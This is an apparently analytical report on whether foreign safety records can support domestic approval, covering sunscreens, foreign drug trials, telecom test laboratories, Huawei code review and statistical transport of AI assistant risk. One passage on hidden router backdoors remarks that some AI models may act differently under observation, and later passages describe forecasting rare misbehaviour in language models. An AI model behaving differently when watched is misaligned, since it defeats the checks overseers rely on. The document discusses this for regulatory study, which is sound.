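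Use is much worse at revealing slow or inconspicuous harm. If a sunscreen slightly raised the risk of cancer 20 years later, hardly anyone would think to report it. The FDA took account of this when it chose which animal tests to require. It did not ask for a general study of long-term toxicity, because people had already used the ingredient widely. But it did want evidence on cancer and reproductive harm, which human use does not readily reveal. DSM supplied a two-year study of rats with bemotrizinol applied to their skin, and several studies of fertility and pregnancy in rats and rabbits, none of which found a problem.

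The FDA waived a second cancer study because so little bemotrizinol gets into the blood. The agency's threshold is 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, and it estimates that even an unknown chemical at that level would carry a cancer risk below one in 100,000. In the main absorption study, 42% of volunteers exceeded the threshold at least once, but only 3% of all samples did, and the average stayed below it throughout.

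B's regulator could divide its work on the AI assistant in the same way. If A's monitoring was good, nine months of use might replace some tests for harms that users notice and report, but it would not replace tests for harms they cannot see.

The trials also had a gap, because the two studies of reactions to light included only people with the three lightest of the six standard skin types. The absorption study found no meaningful differences by race, but it did not test how skin reacts to light. Foreign use might fill the gap if many people with dark skin have used the ingredient and somebody has recorded how they fared.

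The FDA cared more about how DSM had tested the ingredient than about where. It rejected two studies of how well bemotrizinol protects against sunburn, one German and one Australian, because they had not followed the US method. DSM then commissioned two new studies that used the US method, in the same German town and with 12 volunteers each, and the FDA accepted both.

### Why ecamsule did not pass

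Ecamsule, another sunscreen ingredient, also had a history of use abroad, and more people had taken part in its trials. L'Oréal applied in September 2007 and submitted its data in November 2008. The FDA did not respond until February 2015, when a new law obliged it to. The agency's *Over-the-Counter Sunscreen Drug Products* (2015) concluded that the data were insufficient.

| | Bemotrizinol, 2025 | Ecamsule, 2015 |
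|---|---|---|
| Adults in safety studies | 484 | About 1,500, in skin studies alone |
| Highest strength the company asked for | 6% | 10% |
| Highest strength in adult skin studies | 6% | About 4% |
| People in the largest absorption study | 162 | 7 |
| Reports of harm from use | 225 | 9 |

L'Oréal had sent in 26 foreign skin studies of adults, 21 of them with complete reports. All 21 tested ecamsule mixed with other active ingredients, so they provided little evidence about ecamsule itself. Several had too few volunteers, or it was unclear whether they had used proper controls. The nine reported cases of harm included serious allergic reactions, but the products contained several active ingredients, so the FDA could not tell which one was responsible.

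The FDA called reports of foreign experience "strongly relevant", even though people abroad may use sunscreen differently and reporting rules vary. It asked L'Oréal either to supply more of these reports and describe how each country collects them, or to explain why it could not.

Ecamsule was already sold in four American sunscreens, each approved separately. The FDA wanted more evidence for the monograph because a listing would let any company use ecamsule in new formulas, some of which might let more of it through the skin. Experience with the four existing products could not rule that out. Regulators face a similar problem when software makers let other companies build on an AI model, because the record covers only the products that already exist.

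### Foreign trials and bridging studies

A clinical trial abroad is easier to judge than a record of use, because the researchers decide in advance who gets the drug and what to measure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign data* (title 21, section 314.106) allows the FDA to approve a new drug on foreign trials alone if they meet three conditions. The data must apply to the US population and US medical practice, and investigators of recognised competence must have run the trials. The FDA must also be able to trust the data without an inspection, or confirm them through an on-site inspection or other means.

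The condition about population and practice is the hardest to judge. In 1998 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards, adopted a guideline on it, E5. E5 separates *intrinsic* factors, which belong to the patient, from *extrinsic* ones, which belong to the surroundings. Intrinsic factors include genes, age, body weight, and liver and kidney health. Extrinsic factors include diet, smoking, other medicines, and how doctors diagnose and treat a disease.

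The regulator then asks how sensitive the drug is to such differences. A drug is less likely to be sensitive if a wide range of doses is safe and effective, if the body can clear it by several routes, and if it rarely interacts with other medicines. It is more likely to be sensitive if small changes in dose matter or if it depends on a single enzyme that varies between people. The blood thinner clopidogrel, for instance, works only after liver enzymes activate it. One of the most important enzymes barely functions in roughly 15% of East Asians but only about 3% of Europeans. Clopidogrel might therefore work less well in Japan than a trial in Sweden would suggest.

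If the drug seems insensitive and medical practice is similar, the regulator may accept the foreign trials as they stand. Otherwise it can ask for a *bridging study*, a small local study that tests whether foreign results hold for the home population. For a blood pressure drug, it might be enough to give several doses to local patients and see whether their blood pressure falls as much as it did abroad. If it does, the large foreign trials can count at home. If local patients respond the same way but at a lower dose, the regulator can change the dose. If doctors at home treat the disease differently, or if the drug is of an unfamiliar type, a full controlled trial may be necessary.

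A bridging study is too small to check for rare side effects. A study of 300 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 100, but only about a 3% chance if the reaction affects one in 10,000. The regulator still depends on foreign data for rare harms, and the bridging study helps it decide whether those data are likely to apply.

### Sintilimab

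In February 2022 a panel of outside advisers to the FDA debated a case that tested this approach. The American company Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent wanted to sell the cancer drug sintilimab (brand name Tyvyt) in the United States. Sintilimab is a checkpoint inhibitor, a type of drug that stops tumours from holding back the immune system.

The main trial enrolled 397 people with a common type of advanced lung cancer. All received chemotherapy, and about two-thirds also received sintilimab. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months without it. The patients came from 48 hospitals, all in China, according to AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials*.

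Lilly and Innovent argued that they had followed E5, which exists to save companies from repeating good trials. The FDA disagreed, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data*. The agency pointed out that patients in a trial run only in China did not reflect the racial diversity of the United States. It also wanted the companies to compare sintilimab with a checkpoint inhibitor already approved in the United States, and to show that patients lived longer.

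The objection about race was the weaker of the two for sintilimab. Earlier checkpoint inhibitors had worked in both Asian and non-Asian patients, and antibodies like this one do not depend on the liver enzymes that make drugs such as clopidogrel unpredictable. A bridging study might have settled most of the remaining doubt.

The choice of comparison was a more serious problem. When the trial began in 2018, chemotherapy alone was still a normal treatment for this cancer in China, but the FDA had already approved another checkpoint inhibitor, pembrolizumab, for use with chemotherapy. An American doctor therefore needed to know whether sintilimab was as good as pembrolizumab, and the trial had not compared them. In E5's terms, the difference was extrinsic. Even if the trial's result held for American patients, it would not have answered the doctor's question.

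Supporters of the application could reasonably reply that the FDA had changed its mind, since companies plan trials years ahead and need to know what a regulator will accept. In 2019 Richard Pazdur, who then ran the agency's cancer centre, publicly welcomed the prospect of Chinese checkpoint inhibitors, partly because competition might bring down prices. Lilly had promised to sell sintilimab for less than rival drugs. But welcoming Chinese drugs did not commit the FDA to approving them on the basis of any Chinese trial, and this trial's comparison with chemotherapy would have been a problem wherever it was run.

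The advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial before the FDA decided, to show that the results applied to American patients and practice. In March the agency declined to approve the drug and recommended a trial in several countries. Lilly dropped its US plans and gave up its rights to sintilimab outside China later that year, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

The refusal mattered beyond this drug because at least four applications then before the FDA relied on pivotal trials conducted only in China, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Foreign Data Policy Faces Its Greatest Test*. The agency has continued to accept some Chinese evidence. In April 2025 it approved penpulimab, another checkpoint inhibitor, for a cancer of the upper throat that is common in southern China. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) notes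 that the supporting evidence included a trial run only in China, and that the FDA inspected three of the trial's investigators. The cancer is rare in the United States, so it would have been hard to find enough American patients for a separate trial.

### Checking the data

The current dispute is more about whether foreign data are genuine and whether researchers treated patients properly. China hosted fewer than 8% of the world's clinical trials in 2010, but by 2020 it was registering more trials each year than the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. In August 2026, after three deaths in separate Chinese gene therapy trials, members of Congress urged the FDA to reject data from any Chinese site the agency had not recently audited.

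The FDA responded at the start of September with a blog post signed by four senior officials. The FDA Group's *The FDA Just Signaled It Will Throw Out Foreign Trial Data* (2026) notes that the officials say they are applying existing law and adding no new requirements. Their main warning is that the agency may refuse foreign data if it cannot get adequate access to inspect the sites, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026). The standards are the same for every country, and the officials deny making a "geopolitical statement". The FDA has had an office in Beijing since 2008, which should make inspections in China easier.

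A Chinese trial can differ from American medical practice even when inspectors find that the company's figures match hospital records. In Pink Sheet's *First in China Trials May Be Counterproductive for Sponsors*, an FDA official named Kumar said that the agency worries about differences in patients' health at the start of a trial and in the standard treatments available to them. Doctors may also differ over when a disease has stopped responding to treatment. Kumar was also concerned about consent, including whether researchers tell patients about alternative therapies.

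Some in Congress want to exclude data by country. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a report that would bar the FDA from considering data from trial sites in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when a company seeks permission to test a drug on people in the United States, according to Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* (2026). This resembles the FDA's former blanket exclusion of foreign food use, although Congress, unlike the agency, can change the law. The House proposal would exclude a Chinese trial that inspectors had found sound as well as one that nobody could verify. Companies would probably have to repeat some early safety tests, exposing new volunteers to risks that earlier ones had already taken.

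## What does recognition cover in telecoms, and when is it withdrawn?

The House proposal would exclude drug trials by country, and the US telecoms regulator has already adopted a similar rule for laboratory tests. In October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to stop accepting tests from laboratories in China. Those laboratories test most of the new phones, routers and other radio devices approved for sale in the United States. The vote reversed part of a system that telecoms authorities had been building since the 1990s to avoid retesting devices in every country.

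### What the laboratories check

Phones and routers are radio transmitters. Before one goes on sale, a laboratory measures how strongly it transmits, on which frequencies, and how much of its signal spills onto frequencies others use. If people will carry it close to their bodies, the laboratory also measures how much radio energy they would absorb. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) lists these as the main purposes of the agency's approval system, along with making sure phones work with hearing aids.

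In the United States, electrical safety, such as whether a charger could overheat or shock someone, is a separate matter, and private safety laboratories do most of the testing. The European Union covers safety and radio performance in one law and often lets makers declare for themselves that they comply.

The limits also differ. In the United States, a phone may deposit at most 1.6 watts per kilogram in the head or trunk, averaged over any one gram of tissue. The EU allows 2 watts per kilogram but averages over ten grams. Averaging over more tissue smooths out small hot spots, so nobody can convert one figure into the other, and a phone sold in both markets needs both measurements.

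Countries also use the same frequencies for different things. Many American cordless phones transmit between 1,920 and 1,930 megahertz, which European mobile networks use to receive signals from handsets. A cordless phone that has worked in Texas for ten years without causing interference could therefore disrupt mobile calls in Germany.

### One router under a mutual recognition agreement

Suppose a German company wants to sell a router in the United States. In May 1998, the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement that covers telecoms equipment, so the company can complete nearly all the required steps in Germany.

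First, a German authority *designates* a laboratory, which means it vouches for the laboratory's competence and sends the FCC the supporting information. If the FCC recognises the laboratory, the laboratory can test the router, but against American rules. Its report goes to a *telecommunications certification body*, which decides applications on the FCC's behalf. Four of these bodies are in Germany. If the router passes, the certification body issues the American certificate and sends the data to the FCC, which publishes whatever is not confidential.

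The FCC's own staff usually do not examine the application. They review it when a device uses technology for which test methods are still immature, and the review typically takes two to six weeks.

The United States has accepted Germany's judgment about who is competent to test, but not Germany's rules about routers. It also keeps the right to challenge a German certification body's competence and withdraw recognition.

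The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum adopted a similar arrangement in the same month. In the first of its two phases, an economy accepts test data from its partners' laboratories, and in the second it also accepts their certificates. Members choose whether to take part and in which phases. China belongs to APEC but has no working agreement of this kind with the United States.

The FCC participates in eight such agreements. It recognises 39 certification bodies, 23 in the United States and 16 in seven partner countries.

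An agreement works only if each side trusts the other's designations. The EU-US agreement also had a chapter on electrical safety, but the American workplace safety agency insisted on judging European laboratories itself, and the EU later suspended the chapter.

None of these steps involves checking how the router has performed in German homes. This is reasonable for radio interference, because an engineer can measure a router's emissions in a laboratory, while a household whose connection keeps dropping will rarely know that the neighbour's router is the cause. Certification bodies do retest samples of the products they have approved, and the guidance suggests retesting about five percent of approvals. But they do this to check that the routers in the shops match the one the laboratory tested.

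### The American rules on laboratories

Until 2015 the FCC recognised foreign laboratories only in countries that had a mutual recognition agreement with the United States. It then opened the system to accredited laboratories elsewhere, and much of the testing went to China, where many of the devices are made. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), an earlier order in the same proceeding, estimates that laboratories in China tested about 75% of certified devices.

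The FCC adopted that order on 22 May 2025. It bars any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include governments the US Commerce Department lists as foreign adversaries, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies on several other security and sanctions lists. A stake of 10% or more counts as ownership. The rule applies wherever the laboratory is, so one in Munich would lose its recognition if a Chinese state company bought a tenth of it.

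The FCC began enforcing the rule on 8 September 2025. By the end of April 2026 it had withdrawn, refused or declined to renew recognition for 23 laboratories. It recognised about 600 at the time. Some of the 23, such as UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), were joint ventures with well-known Western testing companies. The rule depends on who owns a laboratory, so the FCC did not have to show that any of the 23 had measured a device wrongly.

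On 30 April 2026 the FCC went further. It created a faster review for devices with new technology if a laboratory in the United States or a "reciprocal" economy had tested them. It also proposed to phase out recognition of laboratories anywhere else, over two years according to the FCC (2026) announcement. In 2024, American laboratories tested 3.6% of newly certified devices and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested 12.5%, according to figures in the order from Sporton, a testing company. The proposal therefore affected roughly 84% of testing.

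The FCC made the proposal final on 29 October. The vote was unanimous, according to Neenan's *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (2026). Recognition will end on 1 December 2028. China's share of testing had grown by the time of the vote. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that Chinese laboratories tested 82% of devices in 2025 and American ones about 4%, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

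The FCC made the change partly because laboratories see confidential designs months before a product goes on sale, and could pass them to competitors or to a government. It also wants to be able to compel answers when something goes wrong, which is difficult if the people responsible are in China. And it wants other countries to accept American laboratories in return. Carr (2026) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that most testing had moved to countries that "refuse any reciprocal agreement with the U.S."

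China disputes this. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that China had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and that the American side had "responded negatively". The ministry also warned that the ban would raise costs and delay products, which seems likely because companies seeking approval have about two years to move four-fifths of the testing to other laboratories.

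The concern about secrets is reasonable, but a trade agreement is a crude guide to whether a country's laboratories can keep them. In April, the FCC counted Cambodia and Bangladesh as reciprocal because each had recently signed a US trade deal. Switzerland and India were on neither its list of recognition agreements nor its lists of trade deals. The FCC itself seemed unsure of the connection, since it asked the public whether such agreements "meaningfully reduce the risk of IP theft".

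### Huawei equipment in Britain

A laboratory that measures a router's signal does not look for a secret way into its software. Britain faced this problem after BT, its largest telecoms company, chose the Chinese company Huawei as a network supplier in 2005. British officials worried that the Chinese state could make Huawei help with spying or sabotage.

In 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei pays for the centre, but the centre's staff hold British security clearances, and they examine the source code of the equipment Huawei sells to British operators. In 2014 the government set up an oversight board, chaired by a senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ, to report each year on whether the arrangement was working.

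In its first three reports, the board concluded that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risk to national security. In 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", and its 2019 report was harsher. Reviewers had found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions in the software of a 4G base station. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in the others. Programmers had also redefined some "safe" functions to call unsafe ones, so the code appeared to check that data would fit into memory before copying it but did not. According to the report, British cybersecurity officials did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

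The centre also struggled to show that it was reviewing the right code. Reviewers read source code, but the equipment runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. The centre therefore has to compile the source and compare the result with what Huawei ships. The two can differ even when the source is the same, because compilers insert details such as dates and file names, so the comparison needs an orderly process that somebody else can repeat. Huawei's process was so disorderly that in 2018 the board could not confirm that British networks were running the code the centre had reviewed. A year later, the board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised.

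Huawei responded that it took the findings very seriously, and it had already promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. It also often said it had served customers around the world for three decades without a major security incident.

That record is good evidence that the equipment is reliable, but it is weak evidence of whether somebody has hidden a dormant function in it. Suppose a router contains a secret command that shuts it down when it receives one particular 128-bit message. If a billion random messages reached the router every second for ten years, the chance of a match would be about one in a thousand billion billion. Until someone sends the message on purpose, the router behaves exactly like one without the command, so a buyer can't tell the two apart by their records, even with more routers or more years of use.

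A weak engine part fails on ordinary flights, whereas a hidden command in network equipment does nothing until the person who controls it chooses to use it, probably in a crisis. A function that secretly copies data may already be in use without customers complaining, because their calls still go through. Network equipment also receives software updates, so a supplier could add a hidden function to a router that has been clean for ten years. Similar doubts apply to other products that can act differently under observation, including some AI models.

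Hidden functions of this kind exist. In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that, while reviewing its own source code, it had found unauthorised code in the software of some of its firewalls. One piece let anyone with a secret password log in as an administrator, and whoever wrote it had disguised the password as ordinary debugging code. Another could let an eavesdropper decrypt private traffic. Some of the affected software dated from 2012, and the firewalls had kept working normally for customers.

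The centre never publicly reported finding a deliberate back door in Huawei's equipment, but it did find accidental flaws that ordinary service had not revealed. The board's 2020 report described critical vulnerabilities that the centre had found the year before in Huawei broadband equipment already carrying customers' traffic. They were serious enough that British operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks, although officials had seen no sign that anyone had exploited them.

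In January 2020, the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks, but none of the core. It reversed this decision on 14 July. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020, and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected the change to delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion. It made the ban legally binding in October 2022.

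Huawei called the July decision disappointing and said it was about American trade policy rather than security. The timing gives this some support, because the government already knew of the centre's main criticisms in January and still allowed Huawei a limited role. Then, in May, the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. But the sanctions also created a technical problem, because Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around different chips. Britain's cybersecurity officials concluded that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. After ten years, the centre was still struggling to match the existing products to their source code, and it would have had to start again on the new ones.

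## How much does a record abroad prove about risk at home?

Most failures, unlike those caused by a hidden command in a router, happen without anyone deliberately triggering them. Drug reactions, engine failures and bad chatbot answers occur by chance in a small fraction of uses, so a long record without them limits how large that fraction can be. Calculating the limit for the country that kept the record takes a few lines of algebra, but estimating one for another country requires more data and several assumptions, any of which can be wrong.

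### What a clean record proves

Suppose each use of a product has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, and no use affects the next. One use then passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and *n* uses all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean record would be an extraordinary piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

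(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 uses without harm, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

The classic application is to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12 and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

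The 275 million mile figure is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths occur. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

For the AI assistant that country B is considering, 150,000 clean conversations would put the risk below 2 in 100,000, and five billion would put it below 1 in a billion. But these figures hold only if each conversation is a separate trial. If harm depends mostly on who the user is, 2,000 people who each have 75 conversations are closer to 2,000 trials than to 150,000. In that case, one user in 670 could be vulnerable despite the clean record.

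The 95% means that a product with a risk above the limit would have harmed somebody by now at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the risk has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what else the regulator knows about the product.

### Harms that nobody records

So far the calculation has assumed that every harm reaches the record. If only a share *d* does, each use has a chance of d × p of producing a *recorded* harm. A clean record puts the limit of 3/n on that product, so the limit on the risk itself becomes

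p = 3/(d × n)

If people detect every harm, a million uses with no recorded harm put the risk below 3 in a million. If they detect only one harm in ten, the limit is 3 in 100,000. Hazell and Shakir found that a median of about 6% of adverse drug reactions reach the official reporting systems. At that rate, the limit is 5 in 100,000.

The detection rate therefore matters as much as the amount of exposure. A record of 100,000 conversations in which somebody followed up with every user is as strong evidence as a record of ten million with a detection rate of 1%, and it is probably easier to check.

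The record alone doesn't show what share of harms the ordinary system catches (d), because it omits the harms that went undetected. A regulator can estimate d by searching intensively for harm in a small sample of users and checking what share of the cases it finds had already been caught. If it believes that d lies somewhere between 1% and 10%, it should use 1%, which makes the upper limit on risk ten times higher than using 10% would. For harms that take decades to appear, d may be practically zero, and then even a billion uses with no reported harm set no useful limit.

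Comparisons with human drivers must also account for unreported crashes. Kalra and Paddock note that Americans reported 190 crashes per 100 million miles, but that the true figure may be around 382. A self-driving fleet whose sensors record every crash could therefore be as safe as human drivers and still appear to crash twice as often.

A record can also count failures correctly but leave out what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car's next move. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log gave only the total of four failures, an assessor could not tell whether the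 monitor had missed four dangers or none. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to be cautious with such data can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A regulator who has only the total number of harms from an AI assistant also cannot adjust it for a country where people use the assistant differently, because the total leaves out the users' language and what they were asking about.

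### Adjusting for a different mix of users

*Transport* means estimating risk at home from data gathered abroad, after adjusting for the differences between the two. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce it with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works the same way at any given age in both cities, the answer is to take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's age groups as weights. Demographers have made this kind of adjustment for more than a century. For risk, it reads:

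home risk = sum over conditions *z* of (risk abroad given z) × (share of z at home)

Suppose an AI assistant has held ten million conversations abroad, nearly all in language 1, but most people at home will use it in language 2. Suppose also, for now, that every harm was recorded.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations abroad | 9,900,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harms abroad | 99 | 10 | 109 |
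| Harms per 100,000 conversations | 1 | 10 | 1.09 |
| Share of use abroad | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Share of use at home | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The home risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10, or 8.2 harms per 100,000 conversations. That is about 7.5 times the overall rate abroad. A regulator who saw only the total from abroad, 109 harms in ten million conversations, would see no sign of the higher risk at home.

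The estimate of 8.2 is also much less certain than ten million conversations might suggest, because it depends mainly on ten harms in language 2. If chance alone determines when harms occur, a true average of 4.8 per 100,000 conversations would produce ten or more harms about 2.5% of the time, and a true average of 18.4 would produce ten or fewer equally often. The usual 95% range for language 2 is therefore 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000, which makes the range for home roughly 4 to 15.

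Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the conversations in language 2, which make up 1% of the data. Another 900,000 of them, with harms at the same rate, would narrow the range to between about 7 and 10, while another 90 million in language 1 would hardly narrow it.

Detection can differ between the languages too. Suppose the support staff abroad mostly speak language 1, so half of the harms in language 1 are recorded but only a tenth of those in language 2. The true rates are then 2 and 100 per 100,000, and the home rate is about 80. Applying a single detection rate to the whole record would miss most of this increase.

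Pearl and Bareinboim write about randomised trials, where a comparison group shows what would have happened without the treatment. A record of use has no such group, so somebody has to judge case by case whether the assistant caused the harm, and any mistake carries over into the estimate of risk at home.

### Where the adjustment breaks down

The sum is right only if the regulator has measured every difference that affects the risk, every kind of use expected at home also occurred abroad, and the product is the same in both places.

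**Unmeasured differences.** In the worked case, language 2 looked ten times as dangerous as language 1, but the cause could be something else that varies with language. Suppose all the harm comes from medical conversations, at a rate of 20 per 100,000 in both languages. Abroad, speakers of language 2 are mostly recent immigrants without a doctor, and half of their conversations are medical, compared with 5% in language 1. These assumptions produce the same record, with 99 harms in language 1 and 10 in language 2. At home, speakers of language 2 have doctors, and 5% of their conversations are medical too. The true home risk is then 1 in 100,000, and adjusting for language has made the estimate eight times too high.

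The error can also be in the opposite direction. If everyone at home who uses language 2 asks only medical questions, the risk is about 16 per 100,000.

Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with a version of their two-city example in which researchers recorded language proficiency but not age. If New Yorkers score differently because they are older, the researcher has to adjust for the difference. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, adjusting introduces an error. The data look the same in both cases, so the researcher can't choose between them from records alone, however many there are, and needs to know what causes the difference in scores.

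A regulator can at least ask how much an unmeasured difference would matter. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that established corrections account only for differences that appear in the data. Their method calculates how badly a language model could perform in a new setting if the hidden differences had a given strength. A regulator could apply a crude version of this to the worked case by assuming that hidden differences could double the risk in each language at home. The estimate then rises from 8.2 to 16.4, and the top of the range from 15 to 30. If the regulator would still approve the product at 30, it does not need to identify the hidden differences.

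With some results from the new setting, Lin and colleagues can also estimate the strength of the hidden differences instead of assuming it. A bridging study does something similar for a drug, and has the same weakness with rare harms. At a rate of 8.2 harms per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 0.4 on average. The regulator would have to count something more common, such as wrong answers about drug doses, and assume that it rises and falls with harm.

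**Missing overlap.** *Overlap* means that every kind of use expected at home also occurred abroad in measurable amounts. Suppose that 20% of home use will be in language 1, 70% in language 2, and 10% in a third language that nobody used abroad. The first two languages contribute 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 10, or 7.2 harms per 100,000 conversations. Going by the record alone, anywhere from none to all of the conversations in the third language could cause harm, so the home risk lies somewhere between 7.2 per 100,000 and about one in ten.

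It is reasonable to assume that not every conversation in the third language would end in harm, but any lower figure relies on knowledge from outside the record, such as how the model was trained or how it performs in similar languages. Testing the model in the third language is a better remedy and fairly inexpensive. If 3,000 conversations in that language passed without harm, the rule of three would cap its contribution to the overall rate at 10 per 100,000. After 30,000 such conversations, the cap would fall to 1 per 100,000.

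Overlap can also fail for combinations. The record may include many teenagers, medical questions and conversations in language 2, but no teenager who asked a medical question in language 2. Ten languages, twenty topics and five age groups make 1,000 combinations. Ten million conversations would average 10,000 per combination, but people don't spread their questions evenly, and some combinations would have almost none. The two conditions therefore conflict, because the more differences a regulator measures, the fewer conversations it has for each kind of use. It can merge small groups, but only by assuming that their members face the same risk.

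If the maker replaced the model halfway through, the current one is a different product, and its own record might show only five harms in 50,000 conversations in language 2. The rates would be the same, but the range for home would widen from 4–15 to about 3–19 per 100,000.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sets out a stricter list for carrying an AI test result over to a new use. The object, population, conditions, outcome and period must all match, or somebody must separately justify carrying the result across each difference. In one of its examples, about legal drafting, one study finds that AI systems with higher test scores write fewer defective drafts, and another finds that review by lawyers removes a certain proportion of defects. Combining the two to predict the quality of the final work assumes that both results hold for the same group of cases, and that lawyers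 catch the same proportion of defects whichever system wrote the draft. Neither study tested these assumptions. A claim that an assistant is safe at home because it was safe abroad and home users will be supervised combines two findings in the same way.

### The shares at home are a forecast

The worked case took the 80% share of language 2 as known, but before release it is a guess. If the share turns out to be 60%, the home risk is 6.4 per 100,000, and if it is 95%, the risk is about 9.6. Language is relatively easy to forecast from a census, but it is much harder to forecast what people will ask an assistant.

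The assistant can also change how people use it. Someone who gets a helpful answer about a headache may come back with a question about chest pain. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that what users type next may depend on the model's earlier replies and on the design of the interface. Assigning a probability to every possible message does not show that future conversations will follow those probabilities. In Pearl and Bareinboim's mathematics, the simple formula holds only if the product does not affect the condition z. If it does, the right weights are the shares that will exist at home *after* people start using the product, which no survey taken beforehand can measure directly.

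*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replays a random sample of past conversations and has a new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is used to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, this forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was more accurate than one based on deliberately difficult prompts.

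The replay forecast did less well against a much simpler method, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The forecast was better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Old rates are evidently hard to improve on when the users stay the same and the model changes only somewhat. This gives some support for using a track record after a modest update, but not much for using it in a new country, where the users change as well.

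The researchers also found that differences between the replay and real operation caused more forecast error than changes in what users asked. The two errors could partly cancel, so a forecast could be right by luck. The traffic came from before and after an update to one service, and a move to another country could change the traffic much more.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses one population's ratings of a model's answers to estimate how another population would rate them. An AI model predicts the ratings in both populations, and the method corrects those predictions with the real ratings. It adjusts for differences between the two populations' make-up and for some people being more likely than others to give a rating. This is transport in much the same sense as in the language example, but ratings are far more plentiful than harms, and people may rate a harmful answer highly.

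*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with a difference in scale. A behaviour that never appears in a few thousand test queries may appear daily once millions of people use the model. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among a much larger number of queries. It could help a small country's record inform a large one, but it relies on past queries being representative of future ones. The paper states this as a hope for "many kinds of risks", whereas a regulator in a new country needs to establish that it is true there.

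### How software engineers treat a new setting

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced these questions long before AI regulators did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so one user may find it reliable while another finds it full of faults. They thought it impossible at the time to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure how much stress an environment put on software.

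Even with the missing measurement, heavier use abroad would not prove that a system is safe under lighter use at home. An engineer who tests a bridge under 100 tonnes can be confident that it will hold 50, but software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of inputs that nobody thought of, and people in a country that uses it less may still enter one of them.

Littlewood and Strigini also found that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t* hours without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. More generally, the chance of surviving a further *s* hours is t/(t + s). The standard for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To expect even a 50:50 chance of running that long, the observer would first need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000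 years on one machine.

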